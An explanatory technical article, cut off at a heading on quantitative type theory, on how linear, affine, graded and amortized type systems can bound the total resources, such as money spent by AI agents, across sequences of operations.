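# Linear and quantitative type systems for tracking resources across sequences of operations

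## Why limits on single actions do not limit the total

Linear and quantitative type systems are sets of rules for checking how often, or how much, a program uses a resource. A resource is anything whose use somebody wants to limit, such as money, computing time, memory or permission to open a file. A budget is the total amount of a resource that a program may consume. A compiler or similar tool usually applies the rules before the program runs. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "number" or "text", which the compiler uses to prevent errors such as dividing a name by seven. Linear and quantitative systems add information about use, for example that a program may use a value only once, or that a call to a function uses at most five units of a resource.

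Suppose an agent, meaning a program that chooses and carries out actions on its owner's behalf, has $100 to spend. Before each action, a checker allows it only if it costs at most $10. The agent takes forty actions at $10 each, and the owner owes $400. The checker applied the rule correctly every time, but the rule depends only on the price of the next action, not on what the agent has already spent. The rule therefore guarantees only that n actions cost at most 10n dollars, and it does not limit n.

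The owner could cap the number of actions at ten, which would keep the total within $100, but ten actions at 50 cents each would reach the cap with $95 unspent. A better rule takes the remaining budget r as well as the price c, allows the action only if c ≤ r, and returns the new remaining budget, r − c. If r starts at $100, ten $10 actions reduce it to zero, and an eleventh fails the test. The amount spent plus r always equals $100, and r never drops below zero, so the total cannot exceed $100 however many actions the agent takes.

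However, after the first action the old value of r is out of date, and the program must not use it again. If two parts of a program each keep a copy of "$100 remaining", each can pass every test while together they spend $200. Much of the theory exists to prevent this.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, across 21 software frameworks, in which agents built on large language models overspent. A loop that retries a failing call at a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched public bug reports specifically for overruns, so the catalogue is good evidence that the problem recurs but not of how common it is.

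### Types, judgements and soundness

The purpose of a type system, as Luca Cardelli puts it in the handbook chapter *Type Systems*, is to prevent errors during the running of a program. A type checker does this by deriving statements called typing judgements, whose usual form is

Γ ⊢ t : A

The judgement Γ ⊢ t : A means "in the context Γ, the term t has type A". The term is a piece of program text, and the type classifies the values it can produce. The context lists the variables that may occur in the term, with their types. For instance, price : Dollars ⊢ pay(price) : Receipt means that if "price" stands for a sum in dollars, then "pay(price)" yields a receipt. Typing rules derive judgements about large terms from judgements about smaller ones. If c is a true-or-false value, and t and u both have type A, then "if c then t else u" has type A. The checker applies such rules to the program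 and rejects it if it cannot complete a derivation.

An ordinary typing judgement, like the $10 rule, does not track the total. The term pay(price) has the type Receipt whether it is the first payment or the fortieth. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2025) therefore extends the judgement with an allotted budget r and a bound b that the checker computes from the program text. The actual cost k is known only when the program runs. The aim is to have k ≤ b ≤ r.

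The checker's verdict is useful because of a theorem called soundness. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) quotes the traditional slogan for it, "well-typed programs cannot go wrong". For resources, soundness means that every program the checker accepts stays within its resource bound on every run, including runs nobody tested. Cardelli warns that avoiding false claims of soundness takes careful analysis, and an example of such a claim appears below.

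Timany and colleagues note that the soundness theorem researchers commonly prove covers only programs that are well-typed in their entirety. If an agent's software includes one unchecked library that can reach the payment service, the theorem does not apply to any of that software.

The theorem also depends on a cost model, which assigns a cost to each basic operation. *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with the Quantum Physicist's Method* (Kahn and Hoffmann, 2021) lets the programmer mark each point of consumption with a "tick" of a given number of units, which is negative where the program gives something back. Its soundness theorem bounds the ticks. If the programmer writes 2 at a call for which the supplier charges 3, the bill can exceed the bound even though the theorem holds.

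### Checking before the run and metering during it

A static check examines the program text without running it, while a runtime meter keeps count as the program runs and stops it when the budget is gone. Suppose a program books n seats at $10 each from a budget of $100. A static checker can derive the cost bound 10n. *Non-Cumulative Resource Analysis* (Albert, Correas and Román-Díez, 2015) describes static cost bounds as functions of the input size. The checker then accepts the program only if it can also establish that n is at most 10. A meter works without a bound on n. It lets the program start with n = 12 and stops it before the eleventh booking, which leaves two of the twelve people without tickets.

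A static check is the better tool when a half-finished job is worse than none, but it rejects every program for which it cannot find a bound, including many that would have stayed within budget. A runtime meter that checks the charge only after each call detects an overrun once the money is already spent. A meter can prevent this by subtracting an estimated charge before each call and refusing any call that would exceed the budget, provided the estimate is high enough.

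When an agent picks each action after seeing the result of the last one, there is no complete program to check in advance. A compiler can still check the surrounding code that holds the budget and subtracts from it. Khan uses this approach in a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses one after handing it on, and the running program enforces the dollar cap by subtracting from the budget. Khan states that the compile-time checks alone do not prove a bound on cost.

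### Money, memory and access

The $100 example concerned money, which a program uses up, as it does time and energy. Memory is different because a program can release it and use it again. Albert and colleagues call the first kind of resource cumulative and the second non-cumulative. They also treat network connections and rented virtual machines as non-cumulative, because a program can release them after acquiring them.

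For a reusable resource the total is often the wrong thing to limit. What matters is the peak, the largest amount in use at any one moment. A short sequence of memory requests shows the difference:

| Step | Acquired so far | In use now |
|---|---|---|
| acquire 6 units | 6 | 6 |
| release those 6 | 6 | 0 |
| acquire 5 units | 11 | 5 |
| acquire 3 units | 14 | 8 |
| release both | 14 | 0 |

The total is 14 and the peak is 8, so the program can run on a machine with 10 units, although a checker that only adds up requests would reject it. The peak depends on the order of the steps. If the program had made all three requests before releasing anything, its peak would have been 14. Albert and colleagues define peak cost as the largest amount in use at any state of a run. In preliminary experiments, their prototype improved on the bounds of a total-cost analysis by 53.9% on average and by 92.9%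 at best. *EasyRpl* (2025), a tool for modelling workflows that span several organisations, uses a peak analysis because tasks in such workflows can hold resources at the same time.

Access fits neither column very well, because reading a mailbox a thousand times does not use up any of the permission to read it. The relevant questions are whether the holder can copy the permission or pass it on, and when it ends. But judging each access request on its own can lead to the same mistake as with the $100. A checker can approve twenty reasonable requests and leave an agent holding twenty permissions at once, a combination that nobody considered. The peak is again what counts, but here it is a set of permissions rather than a single number.

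### How costs combine

To bound the resources a whole program uses, a checker needs rules for combining the amounts its parts use. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, gives the three standard rules and credits them to Shaw and to Puschner and Koza, who used them to bound execution time. For a sequence, the checker adds the amounts. For a choice between branches, it takes the larger amount. For a loop, it multiplies the maximum number of iterations by the most that one iteration can use.

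Suppose an agent runs a $5 search, then a $2 check that decides between a $20 and a $35 purchase, and then sends at most three rounds of messages at $8 a round. The bound is 5 + 2 + max(20, 35) + 3 × 8 = 66, which fits within $100. A run that takes the cheaper purchase and stops after one round of messages costs $35. In the notation above, k = 35, b = 66 and r = 100.

Adding the costs of single actions gives a valid upper bound only if two actions in a row cost no more than they would separately. Dall'Olio calls a cost measure with this property subadditive. Volume discounts only make the bound loose, but surcharges can make it too low. If a bank charges $5 for a second transfer on the same day, two transfers of $50 cost $105, while a checker that prices each at $50 gives a total of $100. Including the fee in the cost model, so that every transfer is priced at $55, fixes this.

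Adding up costs can also give the wrong total when a program passes functions as values. *A static cost analysis for a higher-order language* (2012) points out that the cost of applying a function to an argument does not follow from the costs of the function and the argument alone. Mannucci and Thuro's rules, for example, can give a bound that is too low. Suppose a function's body costs 10, each function call costs 1, and the function is passed to a second one that calls it twice. The rules count the body once and each of the three calls once, which gives a bound of 13, but the run executes the body twice and costs 23. Their soundness theorem therefore fails for such programs, though their notation remains useful.

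Counting only the more expensive branch assumes that exactly one branch runs, as in an if-statement. An agent that tries a $30 service, finds the answer poor and falls back on a $70 one runs both branches, so it pays $100 where the rule allowed for $70. A checker should treat a fallback as a sequence and add the costs.

The same rule can also overestimate the total. Suppose foreign orders cost $35 to place and $5 to insure, while domestic orders cost $20 and $25. Adding the two maxima gives $60, yet no order costs more than $45, because no order is both foreign and domestic. In exchange for this imprecision, the calculation takes little computation. A program with ten yes-or-no choices in a row can have up to 1,024 paths, but the checker only adds ten maxima.

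The loop rule requires the most additional information, namely a limit on the cost of every round and a limit on the number of rounds. The second limit usually comes from a ranking function, a quantity that is positive as long as the loop continues and falls by at least a fixed amount in each round. For example, if every round removes three messages from a queue of 12, the queue is empty after four rounds, so at $8 a round the loop costs at most $32. If new messages can arrive in the meantime, the queue may not shrink and the bound no longer holds.

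A loop that retries until a server answers has no such quantity unless the programmer adds a counter. The forty $10 actions had the same problem, because the checker limited each round but not the number of rounds. In the repaired version, the remaining budget can serve as the ranking function. If every action costs at least $1, the agent can take at most 100 actions. Free actions would remove the limit on the number of actions, but not the limit on spending. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can find the exact number of rounds for every program, so any sound checker will fail to bound some harmless loops.

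Resources that are returned after use are totaled by a different rule from plain addition. Kahn and Hoffmann describe each piece of a program with two numbers, where p is the most it needs at any moment and q is the amount it returns at the end. Its net use is p − q. When a piece with numbers (p, q) runs before one with (p′, q′), the two together need p + max(p′ − q, 0) and return q′ + max(q − p′, 0).

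In their example, two children have $5 between them. One wants $3 caramels from a machine that accepts only a $5 bill and gives $2 change, so that purchase is written (5, 2), the amount needed and the amount returned. The other wants $2 chocolate, which is (2, 0). If they buy the caramels first, they need 5 + max(2 − 2, 0) = $5. If they buy the chocolate first, they need 2 + max(5 − 0, 0) = $7, which is more than they have. The net cost is $5 in either order. When the first action returns nothing, q is 0 and the formula becomes p + p′, the ordinary rule for sequences. When each round of a loop returns everything it took, the loop needs no more than its most demanding round, however often it repeats.

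Three families of type systems can help limit the total across a sequence of operations. Linear and affine types stop a program from copying certain values, so it cannot reuse an old record of "$100 remaining" after spending from it. Graded types count the uses of each variable, so a type checker can count a function's spending twice if the program calls it twice. Automated amortized resource analysis assigns parts of a budget to data in advance. For example, a list of 12 messages might come with $8 per message, and a loop over the list draws on that money each time it runs.

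## Linear and affine types: values that cannot be copied

In an ordinary proof, an assumption never wears out. Someone who has assumed that all birds have feathers may appeal to that fact twice or never mention it, and the proof holds either way. Logicians call the first freedom contraction and the second weakening. Ordinary type systems allow both for variables:

- Contraction: from Γ, x : A, y : A ⊢ t : B, derive Γ, z : A ⊢ t[z/x, z/y] : B
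- Weakening: from Γ ⊢ t : B, derive Γ, x : A ⊢ t : B

Here t[z/x, z/y] is the term t with z replacing both x and y. Contraction is harmless if z is a price, because reading a price twice does not change it. But if z is "$100 remaining", contraction lets two parts of a program spend $200 between them.

A type system that drops both weakening and contraction is linear, and a program must use each variable exactly once. A system that drops only contraction is affine, and a program may use each variable at most once. Vollmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025) remark in *A Mixed Linear and Graded Logic* that such restricted logics are closer to physical reality, where people cannot always copy or discard what they have.

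### How the checker divides the context

The ordinary rule for a pair (t, u) checks t and u in the same context Γ, so every variable is available on both sides. The linear rule divides the context instead. The judgements above the line are what the checker must derive first, and the one below is the conclusion:

```
Γ₁ ⊢ t : A        Γ₂ ⊢ u : B
─────────────────────────────
  Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ (t, u) : A ⊗ B
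```

Γ₁ and Γ₂ have no variable in common. A ⊗ B is the type of pairs with one component of type A and one of type B. Applying a function divides the context in the same way, with A ⊸ B as the type of functions that use their argument exactly once:

```
Γ₁ ⊢ f : A ⊸ B    Γ₂ ⊢ u : A
─────────────────────────────
     Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ f(u) : B
```

Suppose a program contains the pair (pay(b), pay(b)), where b is a budget. The checker has to place b in either Γ₁ or Γ₂, so one of the two payments refers to a variable that its context does not contain. The checker can therefore reject the program without any information about prices. In larger programs too, b goes to only one side of every such division, so it reaches only one payment.

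Only one branch of an if-statement runs, so the checker gives both branches the same context and accepts "if c then pay(b) else refund(b)". In a linear system both branches must use b, since otherwise some runs would drop it.

### Splitting $100

Suppose a trusted module supplies a type called Budget with three operations. The first splits a budget in two, the second spends from a budget and returns what is left, and the third closes a budget and reports the remainder. A program starts with b, which holds $100:

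```
let (travel, meals)    = split(b, 60)        -- 60 and 40
let (receipt, travel2) = spend(travel, 25)   -- 35 left
```

Afterwards travel2 holds $35 and meals holds $40, which together with the $25 payment make $100. The next table shows what happens if a programmer makes one change to this program and closes any other leftover budgets correctly.

| Change | Linear checker | Affine checker |
|---|---|---|
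| spend $10 from b after the split | rejects | rejects |
| spend $60 from travel after the $25 payment | rejects | rejects |
| spend $40 from meals twice | rejects | rejects |
| never use meals | rejects | accepts |
| spend $50 from travel2 | accepts | accepts |

The first three changes all reuse an old record. The fourth leaves $40 unspent, which does not risk exceeding the cap, so Khan chose affine types for his Rust budget library. A linear type is more useful when somebody is waiting for the leftover money, or when a program must close a file it has opened.

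The last change would overspend, because travel2 holds only $35. Both checkers accept it, since the type of travel2 is Budget whatever amount it holds. The spend operation must therefore compare the price with the remaining amount while the program runs. If it refuses the purchase, it should return the budget unchanged. Otherwise, a refused $50 purchase would lose the remaining $35. A type could include the amount if the program text fixed it, but when an agent looks up prices as it runs, the amounts are not available in advance.

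### Linear logic and its "!"

These rules come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987. Logicians had already noticed that formulas correspond to types and proofs to programs, so linear logic also gave a new type system. Bagrel (2025) illustrates the restriction in *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* by trying to prove T ⊸ T ⊗ T, the type of a function that duplicates its argument. The pair on the right needs two copies of T, but the argument supplies only one, so the proof cannot be completed.

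The split operation takes a budget and returns two budgets, so apart from the amount it has this type. The checker allows it only because the trusted module supplies it ready-made. A faulty split that returned two budgets of $100 would have the same type, so no linear checker would detect the error. Someone must separately verify that the two amounts add up to the original.

Linear logic would be very restrictive if it applied to everything, prices included. Girard therefore marked reusable assumptions with "!", pronounced "of course". A proof may copy or discard an assumption of type !A. Two further rules connect !A with A:

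- Dereliction lets a proof use !A where it needs a single A.
- Promotion lets a proof mark a result with "!" if everything the result depends on has a "!" as well.

With these rules, Bagrel can derive !T ⊸ T ⊗ T by copying the reusable argument and applying dereliction to each copy. The promotion rule prevents a program from treating a single-use budget as reusable.

In practice a context contains both kinds of variable. *Linearity and uniqueness* (Marshall, Vollmer and Orchard, 2022) lets the two sides of a pair share a variable only if it is marked as reusable on both sides. Two payments can use the same price list but not the same budget. However, "!" is all or nothing. Vollmer and colleagues point out that it restores copying and discarding together, so it cannot express "at most three uses".

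### Wadler's proposal and Linear Haskell

Philip Wadler brought these ideas to programming in 1990 with "Linear types can change the world". The title is partly a pun about changing data in place. A program can safely overwrite one entry of a large array if no other part of the program refers to the array. Otherwise, it has to copy the array first. Wadler stated that a value of linear type has exactly one reference to it.

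Marshall and colleagues explain that this was true of Wadler's system because it kept linear and ordinary values almost completely apart, so a linear value could never have been an ordinary one that someone had copied. It is not true in Girard's logic, where dereliction can take one of several copies of a reusable value and pass it to a function that expects a single-use value. Wadler noted the problem himself in a later article.

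*Linear Haskell* (Bernardy, Boespflug and colleagues, 2017) describes an extension of the functional language Haskell based on Girard's linear logic. It attaches linearity to functions rather than to types. If a function f has type A ⊸ B, then a program that consumes the result f(u) exactly once is guaranteed to consume u exactly once. Consuming a number means evaluating it, and consuming a pair means taking it apart and consuming each component once. A function that turns (x, y) into (y, x) is therefore linear, while one that turns (x, y) into (x, x) is not, because it consumes x twice and never consumes y.

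With this design, existing Haskell code continues to work. The same lists and pairs can hold linear or ordinary values, and a linear function also accepts ordinary arguments. Bernardy and colleagues used linear types to make it safe to process tree-shaped data directly in the format used to send it over a network. On large trees, this was over 20 times faster than unpacking the data and packing it again.

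A linear arrow restricts only what the function does, not what its caller has done before. Bernardy and colleagues state that a linear function cannot assume it holds the only pointer to its argument. If a caller has a reusable budget of $100, it can pass the budget to a linear payment function twice. Each call uses its argument exactly once, but together they can spend $200.

### Linearity and uniqueness

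Uniqueness types, which the language Clean uses, prevent this by ensuring that a value has at most one reference when a function receives it. Marshall and colleagues describe linearity as a restriction on what a program can do with a value in the future, and uniqueness as a guarantee about what has happened to it so far.

Linearity and uniqueness allow conversions in opposite directions. A program may start treating a reusable value as linear, but it cannot make a linear value reusable. It may give up a value's uniqueness, for instance to copy it, but it cannot make a shared value unique again. In a language with no reusable values, no value can have been copied, so linearity and uniqueness coincide.

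Marshall and colleagues recommend linear types for file handles, because a program can discard a unique handle without closing the file. They recommend unique types for arrays that a program overwrites, because an unnoticed second reference to the array does harm, while discarding it is harmless. Unique types also suit spending caps. If the spend operation accepts only unique budgets, a program that copies a budget ends up with two shared values and can spend neither.

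Unlike an array, a budget cannot safely be copied. The calculus of Marshall and colleagues includes an operation that makes a fresh, unique copy of a reusable value. This is safe for an array, because the copy occupies its own memory. A budget module must leave the operation out, because a program that has given up the uniqueness of a $100 budget could apply the operation twice and obtain two unique budgets of $100 each.

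*Is there a use for linear types?*, a 2024 talk at the functional programming conference ICFP, questions the distinction between linearity and uniqueness. It calls the distinction an "alleged divide" and blames it on poorly motivated interpretations of linearity. The talk looks more favourably on systems that make the type itself linear. Such a system would remove most of the problem for budgets, because if every Budget is linear from creation, a program never has a reusable budget to copy. The distinction still matters in a language like Haskell, where linearity is a property of functions.

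### Who may create a budget

Neither property stops a program from creating a second budget. If any code may call new_budget(100), two calls produce two linear, unique budgets, and the program can spend $200. Creating new units of a budget is called minting, and a cap holds only if the program cannot mint at will.

In Linear Haskell, careless minting also undermines linearity. The value new_budget(100) depends only on a number, and numbers are reusable, so the program can use promotion to mark the new budget as reusable too. Bagrel gives an example in which a program opens a file in a top-level definition and then closes it twice. The compiler accepts this because it does not apply linearity to top-level definitions.

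The usual remedy is for the library never to return the new value directly. The programmer instead writes a function that says what to do with the value, and the library creates the value and passes it to that function. For budgets, the type would be

withBudget : Dollars → (Budget ⊸ !R) → !R

The programmer's function receives the budget as a linear argument, so it must use the budget exactly once. Its result must have a "!", and promotion does not apply to anything that depends on a linear argument, so the function cannot return the budget itself. Bernardy and colleagues create mutable arrays this way.

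This remedy is awkward when a program handles several such values. A function inside an inner scope cannot return a linear value that came from an outer scope, so all the scopes have to end together. Tweag (2023), a software company that helped to develop Linear Haskell, describes the scopes as sticking to each other. Bagrel's alternative is a single scope that supplies a linear token, which the program needs whenever it opens a file. The program may duplicate the token, because two tokens open two files, each with a single handle.

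A copyable token would defeat the purpose of a budget, because a program could use each copy to mint another $100. Calling withBudget twice has the same effect. Both designs prevent programs from copying a budget, but they do not limit how many budgets exist. The programmer has to set that limit by reserving minting for trusted code, as Khan does with a private constructor and a list of permitted callers.

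### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

The $100 program needed a new name for its budget, travel2, after a single payment. With linear types, every operation consumes the budget and returns a new one, so a program with forty payments passes along forty successive budgets. *A Calculus for Borrowability* (Chen, Long and Xie, 2026) calls this style cumbersome even for operations that need only temporary access.

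In Rust, every value has one owner, usually a variable. Passing the value to a function moves ownership to that function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Rust is affine because a program may discard a value it owns without using it. Simple types such as integers are exempt from the move rule because whoever defines a type can declare it copyable. A budget value whose type provides no way to copy it therefore always has a single owner.

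An owner can also lend a value without giving it up. Rust has two forms of borrowing, shared and exclusive. Applied to a budget, they work as follows:

| Borrow in progress | Borrower may | Owner may |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | read, spend, give away |
| shared (any number at once) | read | read |
| exclusive (only one) | read and spend | do nothing until the borrow ends |

The program can call `spend(&mut b, 25)` and then `spend(&mut b, 10)` without inventing new names, because each payment takes its own exclusive borrow and the first ends before the second begins. The compiler rejects a call that takes shared and exclusive borrows of `b` at once, because one part of the program would be reading the balance while another changed it.

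The compiler does not prevent a number read from the budget from going out of date. If the program stores the balance as the integer 100 and then spends $25, the integer remains 100. This is harmless as long as the spend operation checks the balance inside the budget rather than a copy stored by the caller.

Chen and colleagues describe borrowing as a division of permissions. The owner of a file begins with permission to read and write it and an obligation to close it. An exclusive borrow transfers all access to the borrower until the borrow ends, but the owner keeps the obligation. *Functional Ownership through Fractional Uniqueness* (Marshall, 2023) relates Rust to uniqueness in a similar way, using fractions of a permission. A holder of the whole permission may change the value, and holders of fractions share access to it. A program in Marshall's system must explicitly rejoin the fractions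 to regain full control, whereas Rust restores the owner's access automatically.

Rust's rules also reject some safe programs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that closes a log file after another part of the program has finished reading it. Rust does not let the programmer move the file into that function while the reader is still borrowing it, even though the function runs only after the last read. Their calculus permits the move by recording outstanding borrows in the owner's type.

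### Escape hatches

Most practical languages let programmers bypass some of the checks. In Rust, code inside a block marked "unsafe" can copy the raw bytes of a budget, and each copy then looks legitimate. Haskell programmers put "unsafe" in a function's name to signal that the caller must guarantee something the compiler cannot check. Even the safe array interface of Linear Haskell depends on a few trusted functions, and Bernardy and colleagues warn that these must really be linear if they are typed as linear.

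Forbidding unsafe code everywhere is unrealistic, because Rust's own standard library uses it to implement basic components such as locks. The ordinary soundness theorem does not cover programs that contain such code. In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues published RustBelt, which addresses this gap for a simplified version of Rust. RustBelt defines mathematically how values of each type must behave, so that a library's author can prove that functions containing unsafe code behave as their types require. If every unsafe library in a program has such a proof and the rest of the program is well-typed, the whole program is free of memory errors and data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes. Jung and colleagues checked the theorem by machine and proved several standard components safe.

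The theorem concerns memory, so it does not imply that a budget module adds correctly. It also covers a model of the language, not the compiler that programmers run. Chen and colleagues surveyed the soundness problems reported against the Rust compiler and found 24 within the scope of their calculus. The calculus rules out all 24, but it does not fix the compiler.

Another gap requires no unsafe code. Rust programmers often put clean-up work in a destructor, which is code that runs when a value goes out of use. But the standard function mem::forget discards a value without running its destructor, and Rust classifies it as safe. Wuyts recalls in *Linearity and Control* that this forced Rust's developers to remove thread::scope, which lets parallel tasks borrow data from their parent, and that they reintroduced it in 2022. Similarly, a budget library that returns unspent money in a destructor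 still enforces the cap, but may never return the money.

Saving data also bypasses the types. If a program writes "$60 left" to a file and loads the file twice, it has two budgets of $60, and the compiler cannot detect that both represent the same $60.

### Support in current languages

Rust has done the most to bring these ideas into mainstream programming, and Chen and colleagues note that its ownership model now influences memory management in other languages. But Rust has no linear types, so according to Wuyts, programmers cannot write, for example, an asynchronous version of thread::scope, because the language cannot force a program to wait for the tasks it has started.

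Haskell's main compiler, GHC, supports linear functions as an optional extension, but passing tokens and updated values around by hand is still a burden. *Linearly Qualified Types* (Spiwack, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) proposes to reduce it by having the compiler fill in such arguments automatically. The proposed system translates into Linear Haskell, and its soundness follows from Linear Haskell's. Bagrel reported in November 2025 that adding the system to GHC was under serious consideration.

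OCaml, another functional language, is taking a different approach. Bagrel describes recent work by Lorenzen, White and colleagues that tracks both whether a program may use a value more than once and whether the value is unique. The research language Granule, in which Marshall and colleagues implemented their calculus, also combines linear and unique values. If a budget were both linear and unique, no earlier code could have copied it, and the program would have to return whatever remained.

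## Graded types: counting how often each value is used

Linear logic distinguishes only between using a value once and using it without limit. A graded type system instead annotates each variable with a grade, which can be the number of times it is used. For example, "call :₆ Query → Answer" in a context means that the program uses the function "call" six times.

A checker must add and multiply grades to work out the grades of a large program from its parts. If one part of a program uses a function twice and another part uses it three times, the program uses it 2 + 3 = 5 times. If a helper uses the function twice and the program uses the helper three times, the program uses the function 3 × 2 = 6 times. The grades form a semiring if they include a 0 for unused variables and a 1 for a single use, and if addition and multiplication obey the usual laws of arithmetic. A semiring does not need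 subtraction or division.

### The application rule

Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard (2026), in *Same Coeffect, Different Base*, describe a rule for applying a function f to an argument u that has this form:

```
Δ₁ ⊢ f : A →ʳ B      Δ₂ ⊢ u : A
────────────────────────────────
     Δ₁ + r·Δ₂ ⊢ f(u) : B
```

The r on the arrow means that f uses its argument r times. The checker multiplies every grade in the argument's context Δ₂ by r, then adds the results, variable by variable, to the grades in the function's context Δ₁. The two contexts can share variables, unlike in the linear rule, because the checker counts how often each variable is used.

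Suppose "call" is a paid call to an outside service, and a program contains these definitions:

```
helper = λq. merge(call(q), call(q))
main   = λh. [h("rail"), h("air"), h("bus")]
```

The notation λq means "the function that takes q and returns what follows". If merge uses each of its arguments once, the grade of call in helper is 1 + 1 = 2. The function main uses its argument three times and does not use call, so its arrow has grade 3 and call has grade 0 in its context. The rule therefore gives call a grade of 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 in main(helper). If main also called the service once directly, the grade would be 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

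The multiplication also corrects the bound of 13 that Mannucci and Thuro's rules gave for a run whose actual resource use is 23. With a grade of 2 on the arrow, the checker counts 2 × 10 for the function body and 3 for the calls, which gives 23.

Nested uses are easy to miscount by hand. If f uses its argument r times, then λf.λx. f(f(x)) uses x a total of r × r times. Liepelt and colleagues give f the grade 2, but their rule gives 1 + r, because the outer f is used once and the inner f is part of an argument that the outer f uses r times. The two grades agree only if r = 1.

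A grade counts how many times a program can use a value, so a grade of 2 on a $100 budget b gives the program two budgets of $100. To track the amount of money, the grade should go on a single dollar. Liepelt and colleagues write □ᵣA for the graded version of "!A", a package whose contents the program can use r times, so a $100 budget becomes □₁₀₀ Dollar. A program can repackage its contents as □₆₀ Dollar and □₄₀ Dollar, because 60 + 40 = 100. If it tries to make two packages of 100, the checker rejects the program because that would require a grade of 200. A linear checker could not detect a faulty split operation that turned one $100 budget into two. Grading dollars only works when the amounts appear in the program text or its types.

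### Branches

Suppose one branch of an if-statement uses `call` twice and the other uses it five times. No exact count describes both branches. Graded systems therefore include an order on grades, written ⊑, and let the checker replace a grade r with s whenever r ⊑ s. The checker rejects the program if ⊑ means "equals", but if ⊑ means "is at most", it can raise the 2 to 5, which is an upper bound for the whole statement.

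A grade can also be an interval, which is [2, 5] for this if-statement. To combine intervals, the checker adds or multiplies their endpoints, so a program that runs the if-statement three times uses `call` between 6 and 15 times. The upper end is enough to check a spending cap, while the lower end is useful when the program must do something, such as send at least one report.

### Choosing the semiring

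The typing rules stay the same whichever semiring the designer chooses. The following table shows some choices.

| Grades | Combined use | Nested use | Meaning of the nested grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts, ordered by = | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 · 2 = 6 | exactly 6 uses |
| counts, ordered by ≤ | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 · 2 = 6 | at most 6 uses |
| intervals | [2, 5] + [1, 1] = [3, 6] | [3, 3] · [2, 5] = [6, 15] | 6 to 15 uses |
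| none, one, many: 0, 1, ω | 1 + 1 = ω | ω · ω = ω | no limit |
| pairs of counts | ⟨2, 5⟩ + ⟨1, 0⟩ = ⟨3, 5⟩ | ⟨3, 3⟩ · ⟨2, 5⟩ = ⟨6, 15⟩ | 6 of one resource, 15 of another |

With the grades 0, 1 and ω, the checker distinguishes one use from several, but not 6 uses from 6,000. The usual ordering has 0 ⊑ ω and 1 ⊑ ω but not 0 ⊑ 1, so a variable with grade 1 is linear. Adding 0 ⊑ 1 makes the variable affine. Similarly, when the grades are ordinary counts, a grade of 1 means "exactly once" if they are ordered by = and "at most once" if they are ordered by ≤.

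Using pairs as counts lets one check cover several resources. Suppose a trusted search function takes a "purse" as an argument, and its type declares that it uses the purse ⟨2, 5⟩ times, meaning two cents and five seconds. A helper that searches twice uses the purse ⟨4, 10⟩ times. A program that runs the helper three times uses it ⟨12, 30⟩ times, or 12 cents and 30 seconds.

Some grades are security levels rather than counts. In some type systems for privacy, grades measure how strongly a result depends on an input.

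### From bounded linear logic to Granule

Numbered versions of "!" go back to *Bounded linear logic* (Girard, Scedrov and Scott, 1992). In this system, a proof can use an assumption of type !ₙA at most n times, where n may be a polynomial such as k² + 1. A function that applies its argument f twice in a row has the type !₂(A ⊸ A) ⊸ (A ⊸ A). The motive came from complexity theory. A preliminary report, *Bounded Linear Logic* (1989), states the hope that types would "yield feasible resource bounds" as well as describe inputs and outputs.

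In *Bounded Linear Logic, Revisited*, Dal Lago and Hofmann (2010) made the system more flexible by allowing "for every n" in types, while keeping it sound and complete for polynomial time. Complete here means that the system accepts at least one program for every function computable in polynomial time, though it may reject other programs for the same function. In *Linear Dependent Types and Relative Completeness*, Dal Lago and Gaboardi (2011) say that systems of this kind accept only a tiny fraction of polynomial-time programs.

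Liepelt and colleagues trace how semirings came to replace the numbers in bounded linear logic. In 2013 Petricek, Orchard and Mycroft introduced coeffects, which are things a program requires from its surroundings, such as a hardware device or a certain number of uses of a variable. Effects, by contrast, are things a program does to its surroundings, such as writing a file. In 2014 Brunel and colleagues and, independently, Ghica and Smith replaced the numbers with the elements of any semiring.

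Orchard, Liepelt and Eades presented the research language Granule in 2019. It lets programmers choose the semiring and use several in one program. The grade 0 in the type (a, b [0]) → a means that the function takes a pair and never uses its second component. The checker turns the grades into inequalities, such as 6 ≤ r, and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas hold.

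Exact annotations can make separately written code harder to combine. A library may supply a pair with a single grade, (a, b) [r], when a function expects a separate grade on each component. *Deriving Distributive Laws for Graded Linear Types* (Hughes, Vollmer and Orchard, 2021) describes how Granule's compiler generates the conversion functions, including those for user-defined data types.

### Two designs for graded languages

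Granule is by default a linear-base language. Its variables and functions are linear, and programmers use packages of type □ᵣA for everything else. In a graded-base language, such as Linear Haskell or Idris 2, every variable and function arrow has a grade, and linearity is the grade 1. Vollmer and colleagues connected the two styles within a single logic. Liepelt and colleagues compared them by translating each into the other and proving that the translations preserve types, grades and the way programs run.

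For a language with only functions and variables, translating from graded-base to linear-base is straightforward. Translating in the other direction requires rewriting the whole program so that each function takes an extra argument, a function that carries out the rest of the computation. This rewriting is unnecessary if the graded-base language also has packages of type □ᵣA.

A graded-base language lets a program split a pair it may use r times into two components that it may use r times each. Linear logic and plain linear-base languages do not, so no sound translation exists until the designer adds an operation that does this. A designer may deliberately leave the operation out, for instance if a pair represents two threads that must run together.

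Liepelt and colleagues found proofs about graded-base systems significantly shorter, and they consider graded-base the only practical option for adding grades to an existing language, because old code continues to work. They do not declare either design better, however. For budgets, the choice of semiring matters more than the design. Haskell's main compiler offers only the grades 1 and ω, and Idris 2 adds 0, so a programmer cannot write 6 as a grade in either language.

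The translations also do not prove that a program with grade 6 makes at most six calls, because their underlying model of execution does not count uses. Liepelt and colleagues describe other recent work that counts uses by giving every variable a starting supply. If call starts with a supply of 6, each use subtracts 1, and a seventh use would leave the program stuck. Soundness then means that a well-typed program never gets stuck for lack of supplies. In 2025 Bianchini and colleagues extended the guarantee to rule out leftover supplies as well.

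### Quantitative type theory and Idris 2

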